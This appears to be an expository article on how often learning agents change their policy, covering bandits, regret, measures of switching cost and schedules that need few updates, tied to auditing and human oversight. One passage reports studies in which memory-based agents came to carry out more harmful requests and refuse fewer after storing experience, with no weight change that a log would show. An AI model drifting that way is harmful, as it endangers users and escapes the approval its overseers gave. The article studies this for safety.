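# Why limiting policy changes matters for the safety and deployment of agents that learn online

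## Learning agents that change after release

Online learning is machine learning that continues while a system is in use. Ordinary software keeps behaving as it did in testing until its makers release an update. An agent (a program that observes a situation, takes an action and receives feedback) that learns online can behave differently next week because of what its users did this week, without an engineer changing it. Such agents pick news stories, match drivers to passengers, time health reminders on phones and complete programmers' code. A change may well improve the agent, but it also replaces behaviour that somebody had tested, approved or got used to, which raises the question of how much the number of changes matters for safety.

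### One agent, and the words for describing it

When a reader arrives at a news site, an agent can choose the one story to feature on the front page from a set supplied by editors. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) designed such an agent in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* and tested it on a log of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page. It drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard method that ignored who the reader was.

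The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose a story based on what it observes, such as a returning reader on a phone and a pool of three fresh stories and a dozen old ones. The rule may involve chance, such as showing the football story to 70% of such readers. The *reward* is the score that the designers want the agent to raise. Li and colleagues used 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

After each visit, the agent learns whether the reader clicked on the story it showed, but not whether they would have clicked on another. A policy that always shows the story with the best record so far could therefore never discover a better one. *Exploration* means showing some readers a story that seems worse to learn whether it is. The simplest method picks a story at random for a small share of visitors. Those visitors get a slightly worse page on average, but their feedback can improve the page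 for later visitors. For this agent, *online learning* means updating the policy from such feedback while real readers use the site. The *deployed policy* is the one now serving readers, as opposed to a candidate still in training.

Researchers call this a *bandit problem*, after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. If it has information about the reader before it chooses, the bandit is "contextual". In a bandit problem, a choice has no effect on later ones, which is a reasonable assumption for a reader who sees one story and leaves. But if she scrolls through five suggestions, the fifth may not interest her because the first four covered the same subject. Her visit is then an *episode*, a run of linked choices with a beginning and an end. The usual model of an episode is a *Markov decision process*,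 in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state (here, what the reader has seen so far) and the action taken. A contextual bandit is the special case in which every episode lasts one step (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, 2026).

*Regret* is the standard measure of how well an agent learns. It is the reward lost over a run compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight:

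$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\Big]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at interaction $t$, $\pi^*$ is the best fixed policy, and the *horizon* $T$ is the total number of interactions. If the best fixed policy would have drawn 600 clicks from 10,000 readers, and the agent drew 540 while learning, the regret is 60.

Definitions of regret differ in what they compare the agent with. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) uses the best mapping from readers to stories, whereas Li and colleagues use the best story at each separate visit, which is a harder standard to meet. Nobody can compute regret in a live system because, as Gazi and colleagues note, that would require knowing the optimal policy, which the agent is still trying to find. And because the definition above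 compares the agent with a fixed policy, low regret in a fast-changing world may only mean that the agent did about as well as an outdated policy.

### Three ways of running it

The site's owners can train the agent on old traffic, test it and then freeze it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix" and count many of the field's landmark successes as examples. The Go program AlphaGo did not learn during its match with Lee Sedol, and neither did GT Sophy when it beat professional players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Gazi and colleagues say freezing worked for GT Sophy because the designers had a very accurate simulator to train in and the essentials of the game stayed the same from one race to the next. A news site has no simulator that accurate, and its essentials change over time.

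Under periodic retraining, the owners collect a day's or a month's clicks, train a new policy on them and swap it in. *A Benchmark for Low-Switching-Cost Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes keeping two copies of the agent. One serves users and stays fixed, while the other keeps learning from the data the first one gathers. When a criterion is met, such as a fixed number of steps, the second copy overwrites the first. Each policy that goes into service this way is a *version*, with a start date and an end date. Performance falls between swaps and recovers at each one, a pattern Behdin and colleagues draw as a sawtooth.

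The third way is to update after every interaction, as Li and colleagues' agent does. Each click, or failure to click, changes the estimates the agent uses to make its next choice.

The three agents differ in their *update interval*, the time or number of interactions between policy changes. Over ninety days and a million visits, the frozen agent never changes its policy, the agent retrained nightly changes it 89 times, and the agent that updates after every visit can change it almost a million times. Researchers call each policy change a *switch* and the number of switches in a run the *switching cost*. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of deployments used to learn a task at hundreds to millions for typical online algorithms, and at one for learning from a fixed dataset.

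The second and third ways are not always easy to tell apart. Behdin and colleagues class Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that releases new versions several times a day, as continual learning, but one could as easily call it very frequent periodic retraining.

### Why researchers began to count changes

Bai, Xie and colleagues (2019) began the study of switching cost for Markov decision processes in *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost*, and later papers followed their list of reasons for limiting policy changes. Their first example is medicine, where the actions are treatments. They say that a medical team can often run only a fixed policy that experts have approved, and that each new policy needs separate approval.

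Most of the other reasons concern the resources needed to change a policy. A video site with millions of users cannot practically update its policy every second in response to feedback, so it gathers data over a long period before deploying a new one. If an agent tunes compilers, places computations on hardware or reorganises databases, somebody has to recompile the code, reconfigure the chip or rebuild the database at each change. In the search for new materials, somebody has to make the samples. Bai and colleagues add that machines running the same policy don't need to communicate until it changes, so an algorithm that rarely changes its policy is easy to run across many machines.

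Matsushima and colleagues come closer to a safety argument. They write that many methods exist for keeping a learning agent safe, but that these often give no guarantee in practice once neural networks are involved. They conclude that each policy needs validation before deployment, and that an algorithm should need few deployments because each one takes resources. Their algorithm learns simulated robot tasks in five to ten deployments. Xu and colleagues add that changing a robot's policy in the middle of an operation may itself be risky. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives more administrative reasons: the cost of updating many vehicles or network routers at once, the burden of testing and ethical approval, and physical limits on running experiments in parallel.

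These are reasons for posing a mathematical problem, not findings. Bai and colleagues prove theorems about reward and the number of policy changes, while Matsushima and colleagues measure reward in simulators. Neither group measured how long approval takes or whether reviewers catch more faults when they have fewer versions to check.

The medical example has thin support. Bai and colleagues back the claim about approval with three works on designing trials that build up sequences of treatments, rather than on how a hospital committee would judge a learning agent. *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* (2021) repeats the example with the same three citations.

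Gazi and colleagues, several of whom work on health apps of this kind, report that investigators running trials of learning agents often have to specify the learning algorithm, its settings and its optimisation method in advance, and cannot alter them during a deployment without invalidating the results. The policy still changes as data come in, but one advance specification of the learning procedure covers all the changes. Even in medicine, therefore, the amount of expert approval needed does not have to grow with the number of policy changes, unless the approving body insists on seeing each version.

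### The claim, and the objection to it

These motives rest on a broader claim that, other things equal, an adaptive agent is easier to audit, rely on and oversee when its policy changes fewer times. This claim is not part of the theorems.

"Other things equal" must mean here that the agent still earns about as much reward, each version gets the same testing, and the policy does not move further in total. If a site changes its policy monthly instead of nightly but makes each change thirty times as large, its reviewers' job may become harder even though there are fewer changes.

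An audit gives evidence about the version of an agent that the auditors tested. Once nightly retraining replaces that version, the results apply to the new one only to the extent that it behaves like the old one, and someone has to establish how similar their behavior is.

Stability is a separate concern because it affects the people and programs that interact with the agent. Readers learn where to look, editors learn what the agent tends to promote, and other software comes to depend on its output. A policy with a higher overall click rate can still work less well for some of these people and programs.

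Human oversight is limited by reviewers' time. If an editor needs a working day to review one version, nightly retraining would occupy her every day, including weekends. No staff could review a million versions one by one, so under the third way of running the agent she would have to supervise the learning procedure instead of judging each policy.

Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, define the trade-off between updating and waiting more exactly than the earlier papers do. A newly trained policy can be worse than the deployed one purely because of chance variation in the data, so every update risks making the agent worse. Waiting reduces this risk but delays any improvement. They look for the update schedule that earns the most reward while keeping the expected number of harmful updates within a set limit.

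The best pace in their model depends on how large the agent's improvement is relative to the noise in it. Clear gains justify early and frequent updates, while noisy gains call for waiting longer or using more of the risk budget. This only partly supports the claim, because updating less often is good advice for only some agents. The model also assumes that the readers and their responses follow the same statistical pattern throughout. An old policy's only disadvantage is then that it is less well trained than a new one, so the model doesn't cover policies that become wrong because readers or their responses change.

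The main objection to a fixed policy is that it becomes outdated, because real conditions change. Change over time in the environment, the users or the goal is called *drift*. On a news site, drift can begin within hours, as a breaking story peaks and fades. Behdin and colleagues distinguish four sources of drift: the agent's own choices alter what users like, outside conditions change as seasons pass or machinery wears, the people in charge revise their goals, and situations arise that training never included. Gazi and colleagues find the same problem in health and education, where policies derived from earlier participants often suit new ones poorly.

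In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began matching drivers to riders with an agent that learned from live outcomes. Behdin and colleagues relay Lyft's report that the agent brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. The Lyft team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive experiments, alternating between policies in live service, before releasing the agent everywhere.

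Behdin and colleagues address the argument that fixed policies are safer. They grant that testers can examine such a policy exhaustively before release, but argue that afterwards it will either degrade unsafely or need people to intervene, and that both carry risks. The point about degradation seems right where there is drift. The point about intervention is weaker, because oversight consists largely of intervention, and the fact that intervention carries risks does not show that an agent updating itself carries smaller ones. According to *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), it remains unclear whether an agent that keeps learning will reliably remember its safety constraints after it has adapted. Behdin and colleagues also restrict their thesis to agents that still receive a trustworthy reward signal after release, and accept that a checkers program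 that already plays perfectly has nothing to gain from further learning.

Staleness is a good reason to reject a policy that never changes, but it does not establish whether 89 changes are better than a million, or 12 better than 89. Behdin and colleagues favour an agent that decides for itself when to update, and their argument allows it to update rarely. They object to periodic retraining because human experts set the timing, which limits the agent to what those experts know. This objection does conflict with the argument from oversight, because a reviewer who has to approve each version needs control over when the next one arrives.

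## What counts as a policy change

A news agent retrained nightly over ninety days makes 89 policy changes only if every night's training produces a different policy. Training may leave the policy unchanged on some nights, and on others it may change what a few readers see or what everyone sees. Researchers count policy changes in several ways, which give different totals for the same agent.

### Counting on a small table

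Suppose the news site sorts its readers into three kinds and has three stories to offer. Its agent retrains each night, and each day's policy assigns one story to each kind of reader.

| Reader | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | football | football | football | election |
| Returning, on a phone | election | election | election | weather |
| Returning, on a computer | weather | election | election | football |
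| *Entries changed overnight* | – | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The switching cost introduced earlier, a plain count of policy changes, is more exactly the *global switching cost*. Bai and colleagues write it as

$$N_{\text{global}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \mathbf{1}\{\pi_k \neq \pi_{k+1}\}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy during episode $k$ (here, one reader's visit) and $K$ is the number of episodes. Each term is 1 if the two policies differ and 0 if they are the same. The site keeps one policy all day, so only the nights can contribute. Monday night and Wednesday night add 1 each and Tuesday night adds nothing, for a total of 2.

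The *local switching cost* adds up the individual entries that change:

$$N_{\text{local}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \big|\{(h,x) : \pi_k^h(x) \neq \pi_{k+1}^h(x)\}\big|$$

Here $x$ is the state and $h$ is the step within the episode. Each visit has a single step, so the total is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. If the site suggested five stories in a row, each kind of reader would have five entries, and one night could add as much as 15 to the total. The formula compares the same step in successive episodes, so an agent that suggests football first and the weather second in every episode does not change its policy.

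The local cost is at least the global cost and at most the global cost multiplied by the number of states and the number of steps. For the table, that gives 2 ≤ 4 ≤ 6. On a site with a million reader profiles, the range is much wider, since one policy change could alter between one and a million entries.

Bai and colleagues chose the local measure, which they say suits cases where the burden of a new policy grows with the share of entries that change. *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* argues for the global measure because, in medicine, changing the decision for one kind of patient is about as burdensome as changing the whole policy. That is plausible for a committee that meets once per submission, though the paper gives no figures. Its other reason is that the local measure can be infinite when there are infinitely many states.

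Both papers count changes only for policies that always take the same action in the same state. A site that shows football to 70% of new readers needs a wider definition that compares probabilities instead of single choices. Under that definition, a shift from 70% to either 69% or zero counts as one change.

### Batches and deployments

A *batch* is a stretch of interactions during which the agent doesn't use new feedback. In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, by Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), the agent's choices depend only on data from before the current batch, but they can still vary within it. In every batch but the last, the algorithm tries each remaining option equally often, then drops those that did clearly worse. On a news site, two similar readers could get different stories five minutes apart even though the agent learned nothing in between.

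This is why Qiao, Yin and Wang (2023), in *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs*, say that batching does not limit the number of policy switches. Wang, Zhou and Gu (2021), however, require one policy throughout each batch in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation under Adaptivity Constraints*, so their batches correspond closely to policies. Even under that requirement, the table has four batches and only two policy changes, because the site used new data on Tuesday night and got the same policy.

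Wang and colleagues also distinguish batches scheduled in advance from changes that the agent times itself. Over a long run, an agent that chooses when to change its policy needs far fewer changes to reach the same regret guarantee, but the editor then cannot choose when they happen. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adds that preparing a new policy takes time, so an operator often cannot make the change as soon as the algorithm requires it.

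In their abstract, Matsushima and colleagues define the number of *deployments* as the number of distinct policies used to collect data, but in their introduction they define it as the number of policy changes. A rollback increases only the second count. The table contains three distinct policies and two changes. If the site restores Monday's policy on Friday, it makes a third change without adding a distinct policy.

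Huang and colleagues formalize this by asking how many deployments an algorithm needs to find a near-optimal policy when each deployment collects the same preset number of episodes. The answer depends on what they allow as a policy. Suppose each episode has $H$ steps and $d$ features describe a situation and an action. If every deployed policy must be deterministic, the algorithm needs on the order of $dH$ deployments in the worst case. If it may deploy a mixture, drawing one deterministic policy at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end, it needs only about $H$. With 50 features and five steps, that is roughly 250 deployments against 5, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They cap the data per deployment partly because, without a cap, a single deployment of an exponentially large mixture would be enough.

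A low deployment count doesn't necessarily mean that users saw little variety in behaviour. The designers may have put more behaviours into each policy, which would give an auditor more to test in each one.

### Price and size

The definitions above treat "switching cost" as a count of changes. The money or effort each change takes is a separate quantity. For the week in the table, the editor would spend two working days on review if each new policy took her a day, or four hours if each changed entry took her an hour.

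Ma, Yang and Szabó (2024), in *To Switch or Not to Switch?*, put the price into the decision itself. Their agent has a log of data from an old policy and one chance to replace it. They define the *net value* of a new policy $\pi_n$, starting from state $s$, as

$$V_N^{\pi_n}(s) = V^{\pi_n}(s) - C(\pi_o, \pi_n)$$

where $V^{\pi_n}(s)$ is the reward expected from the new policy and $C(\pi_o, \pi_n)$ is the price of moving to it from the old policy $\pi_o$. If the old policy is worth 20 and the new one 26, the change pays at a price of 4 and doesn't pay at a price of 7. The policy with the highest reward may therefore be the wrong one to adopt.

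Ma and colleagues object that the global and local costs reflect whether two policies differ but not by how much. To define their own cost, they first sort actions into groups, such as sport and politics. If the agent goes from showing sport to 70% of new readers to showing it to 40%, 0.3 of the probability has moved between groups and 0.7 has stayed. With a weight of 5 on the part that moves and 1 on the part that stays, the cost is 5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7 = 2.2. Since the two parts always add up to 1, this is the same as a fixed cost of 1 for any replacement plus 4 times the amount moved. Read literally, the formula gives a cost of 1 even when the new policy is identical to the old one.

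The researchers tested the method on a simulated road junction, where the penalty represents the delay caused by new signal timings. Starting from poor policies worth about 20, the method found replacements worth 6 to 7 more after subtracting the penalty, and it never recommended replacing a policy that was already optimal. Results on simulated robots were less consistent. For one robot with a poor starting policy, the recommendation matched a check in the live simulator in only seven runs out of ten. The researchers also chose the penalty rates themselves instead of measuring any real disruption. In the main robot tests, they set the rate for what stays within a group to zero, so changes within a group carry no penalty. On the news site, this would allow replacing football with tennis for every reader without a penalty.

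Their general formula also lets some states weigh more than others, which matters for judging size. Suppose new readers make up 80% of visits, returning readers on phones 15% and those on computers 5%. Tuesday's policy then changes the story on 5% of visits, and Thursday's on all of them. Had Tuesday's single change fallen on new readers, the local cost would still have been 1, but 80% of visits would have been different. (Researchers who measure how much of a policy changes in one update call it policy churn.)

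### Updates that change nothing, and fixed programs that seem to change

A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can change without affecting any of the agent's choices. Suppose an agent shows whichever story scores highest. If training raises football's score from 0.62 to 0.63 while the others stay below 0.6, the agent's policy stays the same, and both formulas give zero. Anyone can check this in a table with three rows, but a real agent has far too many states to compare, so an auditor has little choice but to treat new weights as a new version until tests suggest otherwise.

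An agent's behavior can also change while its policy stays the same. Suppose the site's code contains the rule "never show a reader a story she has already opened". Nobody edits the rule, yet the same reader gets a different page each day. If the agent's state includes the list of stories she has opened, the policy has not changed, because it gives the same answer whenever the list is the same.

This reasoning goes too far if the state includes every click the site has ever recorded. Even an agent that updates after each visit then becomes a single fixed function from past clicks to the next story, with a switching cost of zero. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a related idea when it treats every agent as implicitly searching through a set of history-dependent policies and asks whether the search ever stops.

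Behdin and colleagues avoid this result by distinguishing a policy from a *learning rule*. A policy selects actions based on the agent's current state, while a learning rule maps the history of observations and actions to a policy. The rule about opened stories is part of the policy, and the procedure that adjusts the agent's estimates after each click is part of the learning rule. But designers decide what the state includes, so a count of policy changes means little until they have written that decision down. Otherwise an operator could lower the count by redefining the state.

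### Learning outside the weights

Agents built on large language models make this choice pressing, because much of what they learn never reaches the weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the adaptation takes place:

- *In-context*: the agent accumulates information during one session, and loses it when the session ends.
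- *Storage-based*: the agent writes to an external store, such as a chatbot's memory or a file of learned skills, and can read it in later sessions.
- *Parameter-based*: experience changes the agent's weights, or other parameters of the system, after release.

An agent's output can be described as depending on the current input and an internal state, which may include earlier exchanges, stored memories and weights. Counting weight updates tracks changes to only one part of that state. If an agent learns only in context or from stored memories, the count is zero however much its behaviour changes.

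An agent's behavior can change substantially while its weights stay fixed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a frozen model, Mistral Large, a memory and had it serve simulated bank customers. After each conversation, the agent wrote itself a short rule for that situation. When it learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same model without a memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Each task also came up four times, so some of the gain comes from remembering the answer to that task. Even so, the agent acted differently by the end.

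Stored experience can also make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven language models collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. On a set of web-browsing tasks, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The share rose for every model on all three test sets. When the researchers replaced the stored experience with neutral instructions of the same length, GPT-4o's rate was 38%, so longer input does not explain the rise. They attribute it to the content of the memories, which are mostly examples of completing tasks and include hardly any of refusing. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found a similar effect in a coding agent, whose refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%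 after it had accumulated memories. The size of the effect may differ in newer models, but neither experiment changed the model's weights, so a log of weight updates would not have shown the change in behavior.

It seems more useful to count only changes that outlast the current session than to count every sentence in a conversation as a policy change. The session itself is then part of the state, like the list of opened stories. Under this convention, a write to the store is a policy change if it alters what the agent would do with the same input in a later session. Tests still have to cover long sessions, because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, language models can already lose abilities and safeguards over a long conversation.

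Their definition of continual learning excludes new versions released by the provider, because those are not automatic responses to experience. A full record of policy changes also has to include these releases.

### One agent or ten thousand

Stored and parameter-based learning can happen separately for each user or centrally for everyone. Suppose the news site gives each of 10,000 readers a separate copy of the agent, and each copy changes its policy three times in a month. The site has made 30,000 policy changes, though no reader has experienced more than three. By the end of the month, up to 10,000 different policies may be running at once. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect such copies to diverge because they meet different users and tasks, so an audit of one copy is weak evidence about the rest. Since neither 3 nor 30,000 describes the situation alone, the operator should report both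 the number of changes per reader and the number of versions running at once.

A single write to a shared memory can change the policies of several agents at once. The store that Tablan and colleagues used is open to every connected agent, across users and models. Mistral Large's success rate was 22 percentage points higher when it read a store built by Claude Sonnet 5 than when it had no memory.

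### Choosing a measure

The global switching cost is the best measure to use in theorems. It is exact, requires no assumption about how burdensome each change is, and stays finite even when there are infinitely many states. The local switching cost is a reasonable alternative when there are few states and the burden of a policy change grows with each altered entry.

An auditor needs to count more broadly, treating every lasting change to the weights, stored memory, instructions or settings as a new version. This will overcount, since many updates don't change any action, but undercounting would leave untested behaviour in use under an old approval. An agent that writes to memory after every conversation will quickly produce more versions than anyone can review. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that testing after every step is infeasible for such systems, and propose evaluating how behaviour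 changes over time instead.

Users are affected by how often the agent now treats them differently in a situation they have met before, and they have little reason to care how many versions there were. The measure for them is therefore the size of the change, weighted by how common each situation is.

Count and size have to appear together because either can vary while the other stays the same. If the monthly change in the earlier example affects 30% of visits and each nightly change affects 1%, both sites' changes add up to 30% over thirty days. But the nightly site's policy may then differ from the original on 30% of visits, or on almost none if each night's training reversed the previous night's change. The sum is the same either way, so the operator has to compare the current policy directly with the last one that somebody reviewed.

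## How an agent can learn with few policy changes

In an environment that stays the same, an agent can change its policy four times in a million interactions and still keep its regret within a small multiple of what it would be if the agent updated after every interaction. This works because the agent learns less from each new observation as it gathers more of them.

Suppose the news site has two stories, each with a click rate that never changes, and the agent must find out which rate is higher. If a tenth of readers click, the rate measured over 1,000 readers is typically off by about 0.95 percentage points. One more reader barely changes that error. Halving it takes 4,000 readers in total, because the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of readers. An agent that updates at reader 1,001 therefore has almost no advantage over one that waits until reader 2,000.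 Waiting would do more harm if the click rates drifted, but here the old clicks stay as informative as the new ones.

### Waiting for the data to double

The simplest schedule changes the policy only when the amount of data has doubled, that is, after visits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A *stage* is the stretch between two policy changes. A run of a million visits has about 20 stages, because a million is just under $2^{20}$.

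How much an agent loses by waiting to change its policy depends on how much it can lose per visit after learning from $n$ visits. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that loss is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of a click. If the two click rates differ by much more than $1/\sqrt{n}$, the agent can tell from the data which story is better and picks it. If they differ by less, the agent may pick the wrong story, but it then loses less than $1/\sqrt{n}$ of a click per visit.

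An agent that updates after every visit can therefore lose $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + 1/\sqrt{3} + \dots$, or about $2\sqrt{T}$ clicks over $T$ visits, which is 2,000 clicks in a million visits. Under the doubling schedule, the policy always uses at least half of the data collected so far, so its error is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, and the sum comes to about 2,400 clicks. The schedule thus raises the worst-case loss by a fifth and reduces the number of policy changes from almost a million to about 20.

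Bai and colleagues took this idea from an older bandit algorithm, UCB2, which applies it to each option separately. UCB2 scores an option by its average reward plus an allowance for uncertainty, and picks the option with the highest score. When the agent picks an option for the $r$-th time, it keeps showing that option until it has shown it $(1+\eta)^r$ times in total. The designer chooses $\eta$ between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 would double this total with each pick. With $A$ options, the agent changes its choice at most about $A\log(T/A)/\eta$ times.

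### Stages that grow faster

Doubling still changes the policy more often than necessary early in a run. By the same calculation, the stage from visit 512 to visit 1,024 can lose only 23 clicks, while the one from 262,144 to 524,288 can lose 512. If the designer lets every stage lose about as much as the one that can lose the most, the early stages can be far longer and the total loss stays of the same order. *Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (2025) gives the same reason for its schedule, which is that the stages should share the regret equally so that no single stage dominates the total.

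Even constant updating has a worst-case regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, so that is a natural budget for each stage. If one stage ends at visit $t_m$, the next policy can lose up to $1/\sqrt{t_m}$ per visit, and therefore at most $t_{m+1}/\sqrt{t_m}$ by the end of its stage. Setting this equal to $\sqrt{T}$ gives

$$t_{m+1} = \sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{t_m}$$

In the first stage the agent knows nothing and might lose a whole click per visit, so that stage should end at $t_1 = \sqrt{T}$. The later ends follow from the formula: $T^{3/4}$, $T^{7/8}$, $T^{15/16}$ and, in general, $T^{1-2^{-m}}$. For a million visits, the schedule looks like this:

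| Stage | Ends at visit | Visits the policy has learned from | Most it can lose per visit | Most it can lose in the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 970 |
| 3 | 177,800 | 31,600 | 0.0056 | 820 |
| 4 | 421,700 | 177,800 | 0.0024 | 580 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 421,700 | 0.0015 | 890 |

The formula would put another change near visit 649,000, but the agent can skip it because the policy from visit 421,700 loses less than the budget even if it serves all the remaining readers. The five stages together can lose about 4,300 clicks, nearly twice as many as under doubling, but with 4 policy changes instead of about 20.

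The number of stages grows extremely slowly with the length of the run, roughly as $\log\log T$, the logarithm of the logarithm of $T$. A run of a trillion visits needs only about one more stage than a run of a million. Qiao, Yin and colleagues (*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, 2022) point out that even if $T$ were the number of atoms in the observable universe, $\log\log T$ would be only about 5.2.

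Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, give a proof along these lines for any fixed number of options. Their agent eliminates options in stages, like the batch algorithm described earlier, and tries the remaining ones in turn. They count every move from one option to another as a change, so the total is at most $A$ times the number of stages. The total would be lower if a single policy could choose among the options at random. The proof assumes that each option's rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In the same paper, they show that in environments without this regularity, an agent has to give up more reward to keep its changes few.

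### How few stages are enough

Gao and colleagues worked out the best possible regret for any given number of stages $M$. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

$$\sqrt{A}\;T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

The table below leaves out the factor $\sqrt{A}$, which is the same in every row, and takes $T$ to be a million.

| Stages | Power of $T$ | Order of the regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
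| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| No limit | 1/2 | 1,000 |

The first policy change is worth far more than all the others together, and the step from five stages to a million is worth very little. (The formula charges each stage for every visit up to its end, so it gives slightly more for five stages than the 1,000 per stage calculated above.)

Gao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better with the same number of stages, even if the agent sets the length of each stage based on earlier results. For ordinary bandits, an operator can therefore publish the dates of all policy changes before launch with almost no loss in performance.

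These figures are for the worst case, in which the options are so close that the agent can barely tell them apart. When one option is clearly better, the regret of an agent that updates constantly grows only as $\log T$. Gao and colleagues show that matching this takes about $\log T$ stages, which is roughly the number that doubling produces. The five-stage schedule protects against the worst case but gives up some reward on easy problems.

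Equal intervals do much worse. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) analyses them because they are common in clinical trials, where each batch of patients has to finish before its results can shape the next. On the news site, five equal stages would last 200,000 visits each. If the agent shows each story to half of the readers and the click rates differ by five percentage points, it loses 5,000 clicks before it can first change its policy. Under the growing schedule, it would normally have found the better story by visit 31,600, after losing about 790 clicks.

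In the earlier ninety-day example, the growing schedule changes the policy about two hours after launch and then on days 3, 16 and 38. The fifth policy serves readers for the remaining 52 days. Monthly releases would mean about as few changes, but most would come too late to be much use.

Simulations broadly agree with the theory. In one of Perchet and colleagues' tests, with between 10,000 and 40,000 interactions, a schedule of five growing stages had lower regret than UCB2, which used about 50 stages. UCB2 usually had lower regret elsewhere, except when rewards were prone to extreme values. Using fewer stages matters most when results arrive slowly. For a medical study that measures outcomes after six months, Perchet and colleagues estimate that their schedule would take 1.5 years and UCB2 up to 28 years. In Gao and colleagues' simulations of 50,000 interactions with three options, four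 stages brought regret close to that of an algorithm with no limit on updates.

### When the agent generalises across readers

A real news agent sees too many combinations of reader and story to keep an average reward for each. A *linear* model describes each combination with $d$ numbers, called features, such as the reader's age or whether the story is about sport. It assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the agent only has to learn $d$ weights.

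The number of visits is now a poor measure of what the agent knows. A thousand visits by young sports fans say little about how pensioners respond to election news. The agent keeps an *information matrix* instead:

$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^{\top}$$

Here $x_s$ is the list of features at visit $s$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that gives the matrix a starting value. The determinant of $V_t$ is a single number that grows as the agent learns about any combination of features. The agent changes its policy when the determinant has grown by a set factor, such as 2, since the last change.

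Suppose two features never occur together, and the agent has 100 units of information about one and 4 about the other. The determinant is 100 × 4 = 400. It doubles after 100 more units about the first feature or 4 more about the second. The agent therefore updates sooner when it gets information about a neglected group of readers than when it gets information about a group it already knows well.

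The number of policy changes is limited because the determinant can double only so many times. It starts at $\lambda^d$ and, if the features have length at most 1, cannot exceed $(\lambda + T/d)^d$, so it can double at most $d\log_2(1 + T/(\lambda d))$ times. With ten features, a million visits and $\lambda = 1$, the limit is 166 changes. The regret stays of the same order because, until the determinant doubles, the agent's uncertainty about any reader is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times what it would be with the latest data.

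Wang and colleagues trace the determinant-doubling rule to a 2011 algorithm by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) uses it to limit how often its agent changes policy.

Fixing the dates of policy changes in advance makes little difference in an ordinary bandit problem, but here it can greatly increase the number of changes an agent needs. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (Ruan, Yang and Zhou, 2020) compares two assumptions about how readers arrive. If readers are independent draws from one unchanging population, about $\log\log T$ scheduled changes are enough. If they can arrive in the worst possible order, an agent that times its own changes needs about $d\log T$ of them, but an agent on a fixed timetable needs at least about $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000 in a million visits. On a fixed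 timetable, an unfamiliar group of readers may turn up just after a change, and the agent then has to serve them with an uninformed policy until the next date. This can happen even if every reader's tastes stay the same, because it depends only on who visits and when.

In a small simulation in *Rarely-switching linear bandits* (2019), an agent that changed its policy on a fixed timetable made more changes and had higher regret than agents that timed their own changes. When there were only two features, however, the agents that changed rarely did worse than a standard algorithm that updates constantly.

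### Episodes with several steps

When the site suggests five stories in a row, the agent faces a Markov decision process, and its early choices affect what it can learn about later ones. The bounds for such problems use these symbols:

- $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions.
- $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $K$ the number of episodes, so $T = HK$.
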